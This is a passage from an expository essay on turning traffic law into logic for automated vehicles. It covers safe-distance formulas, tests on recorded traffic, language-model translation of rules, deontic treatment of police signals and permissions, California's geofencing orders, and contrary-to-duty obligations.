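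| 30 m/s | 10 and 10.5 m/s² | 0.3 s | about 11 m |
| 25 m/s | 8 m/s² each | 0.3 s | about 26 m |
| 25 m/s | 8 m/s² each | 1 s | about 47 m |

Maierhofer and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking decelerations of 10 and 10.5 m/s². Esterle and colleagues use a reaction time of one second. The difference in reaction time alone changes the required gap by 21 metres at this speed, and the statute specifies neither reaction time.

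The German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 metres at 108 km/h. The rule amounts to a gap of 1.8 seconds at any speed. Section 4(1) contains no figure, so its wording does not make 54 metres a minimum. But an automated car that stays 11 metres behind another at 108 km/h satisfies the formula with only a fifth of the distance that German drivers learn to keep. A court might well find that insufficient, whatever the car's reaction time.

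The formula also depends on what "stops" means. A vehicle that crashes into an obstacle can stop almost at once, in which case the last term disappears. The required gap for an automated follower braking at 10 m/s² is then 9 + 45 = 54 metres, which happens to match the rule of thumb. The German text of section 4(1) refers only to sudden braking, which supports the smaller figures. No official English translation exists, as Maierhofer and colleagues point out, and a reader relying on the English wording alone could reasonably arrive at the larger figure.

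The formula can also give too short a gap, because it compares only where the two vehicles come to rest, and they can collide while both are still moving. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² follows a loaded lorry at 20 m/s that can only brake at 5 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives 14 metres. After 2.6 seconds of emergency braking, both vehicles are down to 7 m/s. By then the car has gained about 16.5 metres on the lorry, more than the 14-metre gap, so it would already have hit the lorry even though its calculated stopping point is no further along the road. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the vehicle in front can always brake harder than the one behind. For the same car and lorry, their figures give a required gap of 35 metres, which is more than the car needs.

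### A vehicle that cuts in

Suppose an automated car is driving at 30 m/s with a safe gap ahead when another vehicle, also at 30 m/s, moves into its lane 6 metres in front of it. The required gap is about 11 metres, so under the simple formula the automated car is immediately in breach because of something that another driver did. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore add a condition to the premise:

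G (sameLane ∧ inFront ∧ ¬O[0,3] (cutIn ∧ P ¬cutIn) ⇒ safeDistance)

The predicate cutIn is true while the other vehicle is partly in the automated car's lane, partly in another, and moving towards the automated car's lane. The formula "cutIn ∧ P ¬cutIn" means that the vehicle is cutting in now but was not a moment ago, so the formula identifies the moment when the manoeuvre starts. The duty to keep a safe distance applies only if no cut-in has started during the last three seconds.

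If the automated car slows down gently, at 1 m/s², the trace looks like this:

| Time since the cut-in began | Actual gap | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.0 m | 11.1 m | too short, but within the time limit |
| 1 s | 6.5 m | 7.9 m | too short, but within the time limit |
| 2 s | 8.0 m | 4.7 m | safe |

Because the required gap depends on the square of the speed, it shrinks faster than the actual gap grows. If the car had not slowed down, it would have been in breach as soon as the three seconds ended.

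The three-second figure comes from the researchers, not the statute. The time starts when the other vehicle begins to cross the line, so a slow lane change uses up part of it. The formula requires nothing during those three seconds. A car that sped up towards the vehicle in front for two seconds and then braked hard enough to restore the gap in time would satisfy it, although a court would hardly call that sufficient care.

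### Testing the formulas on recorded traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from drone recordings of German motorways. Each vehicle was in view for only several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Keep to the maximum speed | 77.9% |
| Do not impede traffic by driving slowly | 99.8% |
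| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave a lane for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.6% |

More than a third of the vehicles failed to keep the safe distance given by the formula, even though it assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is faster than any human driver's. With a realistic reaction time, the share would have been higher. Drivers may break this rule very often, or the formula may demand more than a court would. The recordings are not enough to decide between these explanations, because no court has judged these drivers.

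The three results of 100% are weaker evidence than they appear. A formula of the form "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so a vehicle that never meets congestion automatically complies with the rule about the emergency lane. No such situation occurred in the recordings. The results show that the formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not that they would detect a real breach. The rule against impeding traffic is also very lenient, since a driver can drive almost 54 km/h below the relevant maximum before the formula registers a breach.

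Esterle and colleagues replayed recordings of vehicles merging in Germany and China. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in the German recordings and about 4% in the Chinese ones. These figures are much lower than the 37% reported for German motorways, but that figure is a share of vehicles, while these are shares of time. If every driver followed too closely for one second in twelve, the rate by time would be about 8% and the rate by vehicle 100%. A regulator who requires a low risk of infractions therefore also has to specify the unit, such as time or vehicles. In the same recordings, about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The rule that vehicles from two merging lanes take turns was broken by 1% of the German vehicles and over 2% of the Chinese ones.

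Turning and priority mistakes cause more accidents in Germany than following too closely, and junctions need more complicated rules. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) formalized five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They cite the court decisions behind several of the rules and had legal support from a research centre on robotics law. They tested the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated vehicles. At two real junctions, almost all drivers gave way when required, but only about 90% complied with the stop-sign rule, even counting the majority who never passed a stop sign. Most violators rolled slowly over the line, or stopped on it or just beyond it. In simulated traffic, about 18% broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too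 late. The researchers left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assumed that the automated vehicle had a clear view of the junction.

### Comparing a formula with a second description

Replaying recorded traffic reveals some mistakes in a formula, but only in situations that the recordings contain. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a more systematic check for Chinese traffic law. The method describes a rule twice, once as a formula and once as a state machine, which is a diagram of the conditions a vehicle can be in and the events that move it between them. A program then checks whether the two descriptions give the same verdict on every possible sequence of events up to a certain length.

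Their main example is a rule against changing lanes twice in succession. The law does not define "in succession", so the researchers chose ten seconds. A vehicle breaks the rule if it crosses one lane line to the left and then another to the left within that time, or does the same to the right. Their first formula checked only whether the vehicle had already changed lanes in the same direction during the last ten seconds. Comparing it with the state machine showed that it wrongly put a car in breach for moving left, then right, then left again, although the two changes to the left were not consecutive. They corrected the formula so that a move to the right in between resets the count. For 25 one-second steps, the program checked 16,666,625 states and found no disagreement between the new formula and the state machine.

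In a driving simulator, a checking program with the corrected formula flagged a car that changed lanes twice to the right with 0.9 seconds in between. It gave no warning at the first change and reported the breach at the second. In another simulation, it detected that a car had let the gap ahead shrink below 100 metres. (China's list of 398 test criteria covers far more conduct, but does not by itself supply formulas of this kind.)

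The comparison works because a state machine is easier for a person to check against the statute, while a formula is shorter and easier to use in a vehicle. But because the same team writes both, the comparison can miss a misreading of the law. If the researchers had wrongly believed that the law allows a second change after ten seconds when it requires twenty, the formula and the state machine would still have agreed. Wan and colleagues accept that the state machine may also be wrong.

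### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand is slow, and few people know both traffic law and temporal logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) tested whether large language models could translate traffic rules into formulas. They collected 50 rules from the German code, the Vienna Convention and earlier research, and paired each with a reference formula in metric temporal logic. The prompt contained two worked examples and a list of allowed operators. A translation counted as correct if it had the same meaning as the reference formula, even if written differently.

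GPT-4 translated 35 of the 48 rules correctly (72.91%) when instructed to work step by step, and 21 (43.75%) without those instructions. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-3.5-turbo translated 66.66% correctly, and the best of three open models 50%. On six rules for ships, the method translated 50% correctly.

All of GPT-4's formulas were grammatically valid, so a syntax checker would have accepted even the wrong ones. Most mistakes were in logical connectives, such as "and" in place of "or". For example, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", but no vehicle is at both at once, so the formula needs "or". Only the GPT models used general knowledge to get this right.

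The models in this experiment date from 2023, and current ones would probably do much better. However, the researchers had already done the most difficult legal work before giving the rules to the models. The German code requires drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle, and the researchers replaced such phrases with conditions like a speed below the maximum limit. A driver on ice can lose control while under the speed limit, so even a perfect translation of the simplified text would omit most of the original duty.

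Experts can get the operators wrong too. One of the two worked examples requires a vehicle to signal for t seconds before overtaking. Its formula uses the operator P, which the paper defines as true if something held at some point in the interval, so a single flash of the indicator would satisfy the formula. Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke present their system as an assistant whose output a person should check and edit, which seems the right use for it.

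Work from 2025 and 2026 continues to seek better thresholds and better translation. To handle vague terms such as "not impede", Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguity to Precision*, sort traffic rules by meaning, use metric temporal logic and draw on data about dangerous encounters at six junctions in three Chinese cities. This bases the threshold on evidence about danger instead of a researcher's guess, though a court could set a different one. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements from traffic law for particular scenarios, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) divides the translation into four stages and produces code in Prolog, a logic programming language. Other systems do without formulas, such as one described in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), which searches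 regional databases of laws, manuals and precedents for the rules that apply to the vehicle's current situation.

### Four sources of error

When a checking program gives the wrong verdict on a vehicle, the error may be in a threshold, a predicate, the vehicle's perception or the interpretation of the law, and each needs a different fix.

A formula can misstate the law and still pass every technical test. One of the reference formulas in the TR2MTL collection requires a driver at a roundabout or crossroads to give way to crossing pedestrians and to cyclists on the left, unless the driver is at traffic sign 205. Sign 205 is the German give-way sign, as the table of signs in the intersection study by Maierhofer and colleagues confirms, so the formula lifts the duty to give way where the sign imposes one. A language model that reproduced the formula exactly would have scored full marks. More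 test driving would not expose the mistake either, because a checker using the formula would classify the unlawful conduct as compliant. A lawyer who read the rule in prose would probably notice the mistake at once.

Wrong thresholds are harder to recognise, because there may be no right answer to compare them with. Under the intersection formula, a vehicle at a stop sign has to stand still for three seconds. The sign requires drivers to stop and give way, but sets no minimum time. A driver who stops completely for two seconds, sees that the road is clear and drives on has broken the formula but arguably not the law. Only a court or regulator can settle such a figure. The thesis *Traffic Rule Checking and Validation* (2024) lists setting thresholds for violations among the main challenges in checking conduct at intersections.

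A predicate's definition may not match its name. In the stop-sign formula, the predicate for having a stop line in front is true only when the line is less than one metre away. If a cautious driver waits for five seconds 1.5 metres before the line and then drives on without stopping again, the program reports a breach because it finds no stop at the line. Recorded drives help find such mistakes. Esterle and colleagues repeatedly corrected their predicates after replaying traffic, and suggest that a rule that nearly everyone seems to break constantly probably contains an error.

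Even with a correct formula, the program depends on accurate sensor data. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the follower at 30 m/s in the table of distances must stay 26 metres behind the leader at 25 m/s. If the sensors overestimate the leader's speed by 1 m/s, the program calculates 23 metres and accepts a gap of 24 metres, which is too short. Wan and colleagues warn that an error in a vehicle's position can exceed half the width of a lane marking, so a program cannot tell whether a tyre has crossed the line. Published evaluations mostly avoid this problem because they use drone recordings or simulations, which show the whole scene from outside. A car on the road has only its own view, and other vehicles block part of it. In their survey, Manas and colleagues identify the interaction between unreliable perception, legal compliance and the need to justify decisions as a major remaining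 difficulty.

### No operator for duty

Temporal logic describes what happens along a trace and has no operator for "ought". The formula G (v ≤ 50) is true of a car that obeys a speed limit of 50 km/h, but also of a car stuck in a traffic jam or one whose engine cannot go any faster. An engineer could use the same formula to specify a lift motor, with no law involved.

Expressing the duty would require something like OUGHT [G (v ≤ 50)], which, like any obligation, can be true when the part in brackets is false. A monitor evaluates only the part in brackets. The "ought" exists in the minds of the people who chose the formula and in the documents that specify what they should do when it is false.

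This is often enough for checking whether the conduct in a log matched the norm. But the formula does not specify who has the duty or which authority issued it. It also treats all breaches alike, since 51 km/h and 150 km/h both make it false. Signal temporal logic, a related language, can be used to calculate by how much a trace satisfies or misses a condition, which here gives −1 and −100 km/h. That helps a planner choose the smaller breach when it cannot avoid both, though a difference in km/h does not measure how serious a breach is legally.

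Express permissions are harder to represent in temporal logic. If a sign allows cyclists to use a bus lane, a temporal formula can only be written so that their presence there is no longer a breach. It cannot distinguish this strong permission from the mere absence of a prohibition. Some researchers have therefore written traffic rules in deontic logics, which have separate operators for obligation and permission.

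## Permissions, exceptions and official orders

A police officer waves a driverless car into a junction while the light is red. Human drivers know that the officer's signal overrides the light. But if the car's software contains only a list of prohibitions, that list can't include the signal, which forbids nothing, so "do not enter on red" still applies. The software also needs norms that permit actions, and a way to work out which norm prevails.

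### Weak and strong permission

An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted, in von Wright's sense, if an authority has expressly allowed it. Driving off at a green light is strongly permitted because traffic law expressly allows it. Humming at the wheel is only weakly permitted, because no rule forbids or expressly allows it.

With N for the norms in force and *a* for an act, a program can test for both kinds:

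*a* is weakly permitted if F*a* does not follow from N

*a* is strongly permitted if P*a* follows from N

A weak permission cannot override a prohibition, because it is only the absence of one. Once the light turns red, F*a* follows from N and the weak permission to enter no longer exists. The officer's wave adds a norm to N that permits entry. This conflicts with the norm that forbids it, so one must override the other.

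Strong permissions can also limit later rule-making. If a national statute does not mention delivery robots, a city with general powers over its pavements can ban the robots without conflict. If the statute expressly allows them on all pavements, the city's ban conflicts with a higher-ranking norm, and a court would normally set the ban aside. Parliament can still reverse this, but it has to repeal the permission. Similarly, if a software update adds a prohibition that contradicts a stored permission, the program can alert an engineer, whereas it would accept a new prohibition on a weakly permitted act without an alert.

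### Two rules and a priority

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic determines which norm gives way at the red light. Article 6 requires road users to obey promptly the instructions of authorised officials directing traffic. These instructions take precedence over road signs, traffic lights, road markings and traffic regulations. (The United States has not joined the Convention, but California's Vehicle Code likewise requires drivers to obey signals unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise.)

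An engineer can write this as two defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless something stronger defeats them. The arrow ⇝ means "if … then normally", and r2 > r1 means that r2 is the stronger rule:

r1: the light is red ⇝ F enter

r2: an authorised official waves the vehicle on ⇝ P enter

r2 > r1

The light is red and an official is waving. To find out whether the car may enter, the program reasons as follows:

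1. The condition of r2 holds, so there is a reason to conclude P enter.
2. The program looks for rules with the opposite conclusion and finds r1, whose condition also holds.
3. Because r2 > r1, r2 defeats r1.
4. No other rule opposes r2, so P enter follows. F enter does not, because its only support was r1.

If the officer lowers the arm and turns away, r2 no longer applies, and the same procedure yields F enter without any edit to r1. In classical logic, r1 and r2 would instead contradict each other, because new facts never cancel an old conclusion.

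An officer who waves a car on is often ordering it to move, not just permitting it, because the Convention obliges drivers to obey. In that case, the conclusion of r2 should be O enter. In the usual systems of deontic logic, O enter implies P enter, so the car may enter under either reading. The readings differ if the car stays where it is, which breaks the law if the wave was an order but not if it was only a permission.

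Section 36 of the German Road Traffic Regulation gives police signals priority over all other rules, but drivers still have a duty of care. If a child runs into the road after an officer has waved the car on, the car must stop. The program therefore needs a third rule that forbids entry when somebody is in the way, and this rule must take priority over r2.

### A costume, a road worker and two officers

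Rule r2 applies only if the person waving is an authorised official, and a camera cannot detect authority. A constitutive norm has to connect what the camera detects with the legal status. Such norms have the form "X counts as Y in context C": a person whom the police have appointed counts as an authorised official while directing traffic. The car cannot check the appointment, so its designer has to use a substitute:

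c1: the person wears a police uniform and directs traffic ⇝ the person is an authorised official

Suppose the person is in costume, on the way to a fancy-dress party. Under a second rule, c2, someone in a costume is not an official, and c2 takes priority over c1 (c2 > c1). The condition of r2 is then not met, so r1 forbids entry again. Alcaraz distinguishes reasons that defeat a norm from reasons that reinstate it. Here the wave would defeat the red-light rule, but the costume reinstates it. He warns that finding such reasons by hand is hard enough to limit where agents of this kind can be used, and he proposes an algorithm to extract them.

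Telling a real officer from an impostor is harder than getting the logic right. A good costume looks like a uniform, so c2 rarely helps unless something else reveals the impostor. Article 6 requires officials to be easily identifiable at a distance, by day and night, which helps a car recognise real officers but not reject impostors. A designer can reduce the danger by making the car check that the junction is clear before it acts on any wave.

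Whether a road worker has authority depends on the norm. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), defines "emergency response official" to include, among others, emergency dispatchers, police officers and first responders. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, also counts civilian traffic control officers. When a driverless heavy truck needs a detour, the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the remote staff to follow directions from "traffic control personnel" as well as first responders. A worker with a stop sign at a roadworks site can therefore direct such a truck onto a detour, but it is uncertain whether that worker is an emergency response official. The program needs a separate predicate for each purpose, because a single predicate "official" would hide this difference.

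Now suppose that a second genuine officer holds up a hand to stop the car while the first is waving it on. This requires another rule:

r4: an authorised official signals the vehicle to stop ⇝ F enter

Neither r2 nor r4 is stronger than the other, so the program cannot conclude P enter, which r4 opposes. It cannot conclude F enter either, because r2 opposes it and neither r1 nor r4 is stronger than r2. Before the officers arrived, the program could prove that entry was forbidden, but it cannot now that they disagree.

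This is dangerous if the planner treats everything it cannot prove forbidden as allowed, because the car would then have a weak permission to enter on red, past an officer with a raised hand. The designer should require a strong permission at a red light, so that the car enters only if P enter follows. Here it would wait, as a careful driver would. A further priority, such as ranking a signal to stop above a signal to go, would also work. That seems sensible, but the designer would be adding it, because Article 6 does not rank one official above another.

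### Rights, duties, privileges and powers

The officer changes what the law requires of one car by moving an arm. The operators O, F and P can describe the car's legal position before and after, but not the officer's ability to change it. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave the classic account of this ability in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). He complained that lawyers used "right" for several different things, so he separated four of them and paired each with the other party's legal position.

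| One party has a | The other party has a | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| right | duty | Drivers on the cross street have a right that the driver facing the red light stay out, and that driver has a duty to do so |
| privilege | no-right | After the wave, the driver may enter, and the others no longer have a right that the driver stay out |
| power | liability | The officer can change the driver's duties by a signal, and the driver is subject to that change |
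| immunity | disability | The person in costume cannot change the driver's duties, so the driver is immune from the attempt |

Hohfeld uses "liability" to mean only that someone else has the power to change one's legal position. It involves no wrongdoing or compensation, and it can be welcome, as when an officer releases a driver from the duty to wait. In ordinary legal usage, liability means being answerable for a breach or a harm.

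Having a power also differs from having permission to use it. An officer who waves cars through a junction for fun may be breaking police regulations, but a driver who obeys has still received an official instruction. Statutes blur the distinction by using "may" for both. When a statute provides that an official may issue an order, the important question is usually whether the order creates a duty for someone else.

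### Geofencing orders in California

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect on 1 July 2026 and contains a power of this kind. It applies to manufacturers whose vehicles operate with no human operator on board. An emergency response official "may issue" an emergency geofencing message, which directs autonomous vehicles to leave or avoid an area. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to do so. In Hohfeld's terms, the official has a power and the manufacturer has a liability, which the message turns into a duty.

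California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes officials asking a manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area "within two minutes". The statutory deadline applies only to the manufacturer's direction, not to the cars' departure. If a message arrives at 14:00 and the company instructs its cars at 14:01, it has met the deadline, even if a car stuck behind a fire engine takes until 14:09 to leave. The company may still face consequences for what its cars do. California Insider quotes a DMV statement that violations of the restriction may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, and CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that companies can face penalties if their vehicles drive through active emergency zones.

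The statute creates a duty to leave the area but does not expressly permit breaking traffic rules on the way out. A car at a red light inside the area still has to wait, unless an officer waves it on or another exception applies. Under the DMV's deployment rules, for example, manufacturers certify that their vehicles follow traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. That exception could presumably cover a car with flames approaching, but the case is weaker for a car that is only blocking a fire hose.

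An official may send the manufacturer an order by any commonly available means of communication and identify the place by address, intersection, coordinates or another customary method. The manufacturer then has to work out where the order applies. If a dispatcher phones to close "Fifth and Mission", somebody has to draw a boundary on a map, and the statute does not specify how far from the corner it should be.

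The manufacturer also has to authenticate the order, since a forged message could clear its cars from the streets around a stadium just as a concert ends. Section 38751 sets no method for this, but it gives the manufacturer 30 business days to provide the necessary information after an official gives notice of wanting to issue such messages. The company could use that time to set up codes or a secure channel. Two minutes is little time to check an unfamiliar sender, so it is probably wiser to obey first and verify afterwards, because an unnecessary detour does less harm than a car in the middle of a rescue.

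Even a genuine official has this power only in an emergency, which the statute defines as a sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action. A marathon that the city has planned for months does not fit the definition. On this reading, a geofencing message about the marathon creates no duty under the section, because the official lacks the power to create one, which Hohfeld called a disability.

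### When an order ends

An order also needs a way to end. The DMV's first draft kept an avoidance area in place until the agency that requested it cleared it. SFMTA (2025), writing with San Francisco's police and fire departments, objected that this would burden dispatchers and first responders. It pointed out that under the statute the official sets an initial duration and can extend it, so the order lapses if nobody acts. The DMV agreed that its draft was inconsistent with the statute and changed the definition to match (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*).

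Under the draft, a street could stay closed to driverless cars for days after a small fire if somebody forgot to lift the order, whereas under the adopted rule, cars could return to a fire that is still burning if somebody forgot to extend it. Neither the statute nor the adopted rule mentions ending an order early, so an official who closed a street for two hours and finished in 20 minutes has no stated procedure for reopening it. A follow-up message would probably be enough, but the software needs a rule for processing one.

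Suppose that an official closes an area from 14:00 to 15:00 and sends an extension to 16:00 that arrives only at 15:05.

| Time | What happens | What it means for a car outside the area |
|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | No order exists | Entry is weakly permitted |
| 14:00 | The manufacturer receives the order | The manufacturer must direct its fleet by 14:02 |
| 14:01 | The car receives the direction | It must stay out |
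| 15:00 | The order lapses | Entry is weakly permitted again |
| 15:05 | The late extension arrives | The manufacturer should direct its fleet by 15:07 |

A car that enters at 15:03 has not disobeyed any order in force at that time. But a program that checks the car's trace that evening against a list showing the area as closed from 14:00 to 16:00 will report a breach. To avoid this, the program needs a history of the norms as well as of the car's movements. The history has to include when each order applied and when it reached the manufacturer and the car, because an extension sent at 14:55 and received at 15:05 raises a different question about who was at fault.

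Other orders grant permission. Under the DMV's definitions, the highway patrol, the state transport department or a local authority can open an "alternate route" in an emergency. The route may take large trucks along roads that are "not otherwise legal" for them, and it lasts only until the incident ends or the regular route reopens. The authorities can thus grant a strong permission that overrides legal size limits. A driverless truck still cannot rely on the signs alone. If the route conflicts with a limit on height, length or weight, the manufacturer must ensure that the truck can park legally while somebody confirms that the route is lawful and physically possible.

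The truck may use the alternate route only for safety, not to continue its journey for a commercial reason. A log of its positions would not show why the truck took the route.

### Instructions from road safety agents

The UN instruments on automated driving raise the same problem for officials on the road. A British proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would expand the draft guidance on "road safety agents". The automated driving system (ADS) must have strategies to detect and respond to these agents' instructions. The proposal's examples are instructions to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a particular road and not overtake. Road safety agents might give them through lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs or light-bar messages. The guidance document explains the UN rules and adds no obligations to them.

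Most of these examples impose a duty, and none expressly lifts a prohibition as the wave at the red light does. "Move out of the way" comes closest, since the only free space may be beyond the stop line. A manufacturer that follows the list could build a car that obeys every order to stop but has no procedure for responding when an officer tells it to break a rule.

The software does not have to interpret every instruction itself. Under the proposal, a person in the vehicle may take over in some designs, a remote operator may intervene, or the manufacturer may let the official drive the car. California requires remote staff to answer an official's call within 30 seconds and to be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it or move it as the official directs. These arrangements avoid the difficulty of reading gestures, provided that the car detects or the officer realises that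 help is needed.

Recognition is already a practical problem. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told PERF, a US police research organisation, that motorcycle officers were stopping traffic at an intersection for a motorcade when a driverless Waymo car stopped, then drove round an officer into the motorcade's lane. His account does not explain why, but a car that classified the officer as an obstacle would probably have done the same. He said the vast majority of his department's problems with Waymo were inconsistent responses to traffic control, opportunistic driving, and blocking or impeding traffic.

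People outside a car can't easily tell whether it has recognised an order or only stopped for an obstacle. California's earlier draft required an indicator that officials could read from outside the car and that showed when the car would remain stopped. SFMTA criticised the DMV for removing both requirements. Such an indicator might have shown an officer in Austin that the car was about to move.

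### Exceptions in temporal logic

Most researchers who formalise traffic rules have concentrated on the rules and neglected the exceptions. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, try to fill this gap. They define an exception as a case in which a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, and a violation as a case in which someone breaks the rule. Their main example is also a red light, but an emergency vehicle behind the car takes the place of the officer. In simplified form, the basic rule is

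G (atRed ⇒ stopBeforeLine)

and the version with the exception is

G (atRed ⇒ stopBeforeLine ∨ (emergencyVehicleBehind ∧ crossLine))

Crossing the line satisfies the second formula if an emergency vehicle is behind the car and breaches it otherwise. But a car that stays put and blocks an ambulance also satisfies the formula, because "or" requires only one of the two alternatives. The formula therefore permits the car to make way but does not require it. Manas and Paschke intend a duty, since they say that a test fails the specification when the car stays behind the line. To express that duty, they would need another formula that requires the car to make way, with its own exceptions for cases such as a cyclist in the junction.

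The legal basis for the exception is also less direct than the formula. Manas and Paschke cite a provision in section 35 of the German Road Traffic Regulation that frees emergency vehicles from traffic rules. In Hohfeld's terms, this is the ambulance's privilege, and it does not extend to the car in front. Section 38 gives other drivers a duty to clear the way immediately, but whether that duty allows them to cross a stop line on red is open to interpretation.

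The tests covered two situations, the red light with an emergency vehicle and a green light with a pedestrian on the crossing. Each had one scenario in which the car handled the exception and one altered so that it did not. The tests show that the method can run, but four scenarios are too few to estimate how often it would be wrong. They also relied on the car having detected the exceptional situation correctly, and there was no check for a siren or blue light. Without that check, an ambulance returning empty to its station would count as an emergency.

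Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 37 metres in that time. Manas and Paschke therefore suggest checking exceptions only when something triggers them, such as a pedestrian or an emergency vehicle. Exceptional situations are rare or absent in the usual datasets, so replaying recorded traffic would reveal few mistakes in such formulas.

### Fixed priorities, defeasible rules and rulebooks

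The simplest way to resolve conflicts is a fixed ranking of sources. The Vienna Convention provides part of one, placing officials above traffic lights and traffic lights above priority signs. A program only has to find the highest-ranked source that covers the manoeuvre, and a lawyer can check the ranking in minutes. The method fails when the right answer depends on the content of an instruction. A ranking that always puts officials first would send the car towards the child who ran out after the wave, and a truck towards the low bridge. It also doesn't settle disagreements between two officers of the same rank.

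Defeasible rules can express these limits, because an engineer can add a stronger rule for the child without changing the officer's general authority. Manas and Paschke mention earlier work in which Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues used a defeasible deontic logic to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. But somebody has to write each exception and priority, and the method doesn't measure how serious a breach is. Suppose a car has to leave a geofenced area, but one exit requires crossing a solid line and the other requires driving the wrong way down a one-way street. Without a suitable exception, the correct conclusion from the rules is that taking either exit and staying are all forbidden, which doesn't help the car choose.

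A ranked rulebook is designed for this choice. In the version that Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, each rule scores every possible path by how badly the path violates it, with zero for no violation. The rules have an order of priority, though some may be equal or unranked. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, there is a more important rule it violates less badly. If driving the wrong way ranks as worse than crossing a solid line, the car crosses the line to leave the area.

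Rulebooks handle permissions badly, as the example of being waved through a red light shows. The table lists the scores for three rules, from most to least important.

| The car's choice | Obey officials' orders | Do not enter on red | Keep moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wave is an order: go | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The wave is an order: stay | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The wave is a permission: go | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The wave is a permission: stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

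If the wave is an order, the first rule requires the car to go. If it is only a permission, staying violates neither of the first two rules, so the car stays and never uses the permission. An engineer could move "keep moving" above "do not enter on red", but the car would then also drive through red lights when no officer was there. When the car obeys an order to go, the rulebook still gives it a score of 1 for entering on red, although this is not an infraction in law. In Britain, where authorisation depends on the risk of infractions, a manufacturer that counted violations this way would overstate that risk for its own vehicles.

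Giving the red-light rule a score of zero whenever an official has permitted entry fixes this. Working out when the score should be zero requires r1, r2 and the priority between them, so a designer could use defeasible rules to determine what counts as a breach and a rulebook to choose between options when all of them involve a breach.

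## What follows a breach: further duties, penalties and liability

A driver who hits a parked car has broken one duty and now has others, such as stopping, making the scene safe and leaving a name and address. The driver may also be fined, and the parked car's owner may claim the cost of repairs. When a vehicle drives itself, its software has to carry out some of these new duties, and a company, the vehicle's keeper or an insurer has to pay.

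### A duty to stop after a collision

Logicians call a duty that arises from the breach of another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. The law is full of them, but the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) that the usual logic of obligation cannot handle them. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. The same puzzle arises for a vehicle on a fast road:

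1. The vehicle ought not to collide.
2. It ought to be that, if the vehicle does not collide, it does not stop on the carriageway.
3. If the vehicle collides, it ought to stop on the carriageway.
4. The vehicle collides.

Most people would accept all four without noticing a problem. Section 34 of the German Road Traffic Regulation, for instance, requires anyone involved in an accident to stop immediately. Now let c mean "the vehicle collides", s "it stops on the carriageway", and → "if … then", with O again for "it is obligatory that":

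1. O¬c
2. O(¬c → ¬s)
3. c → Os
4. c

In standard deontic logic, if O(p → q) and Op are both true, then so is Oq. Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O¬s, which means the vehicle ought not to stop. Lines 3 and 4 give Os by ordinary reasoning, which means it ought to stop. But the logic has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, ¬(Os ∧ O¬s), so the four lines contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could derive any duty, including a duty to drive off at full speed.

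Rewriting line 2 or line 3 does not help much. If line 3 becomes O(c → s), to match line 2, the contradiction disappears, but O(c → s) already follows from line 1 alone, because in logic "if c then s" is true whenever c is false. Line 1 likewise implies O(c → ¬s), so a duty not to collide would imply both a duty to stop after a collision and a duty to drive on after one. Rewriting line 2 as ¬c → O¬s also fails, because once the vehicle has collided, the line is true whatever duty follows the arrow, so it adds nothing.

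In a collision, the duties can be separated by time, because the vehicle must not stop before the impact and must stop afterwards. This does not work when the breach and the further duty coincide. Suppose a car ought not to stand on the hard shoulder, ought to have its hazard lights off if it is not standing there, and ought to have them on if it is. A car standing there without an emergency breaks the first duty for as long as it owes the last one.

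### Conditional duties and chains of compensation

One solution is to make the condition part of the obligation. O(s | c) means that, given a collision, the vehicle ought to stop. The logician Bengt Hansson proposed the usual interpretation in 1969. Given a ranking of the possible situations from best to worst, O(s | c) is true if the vehicle stops in the best of those that include a collision.

| Rank | Does the vehicle collide? | Does it stop on the carriageway? |
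|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no |
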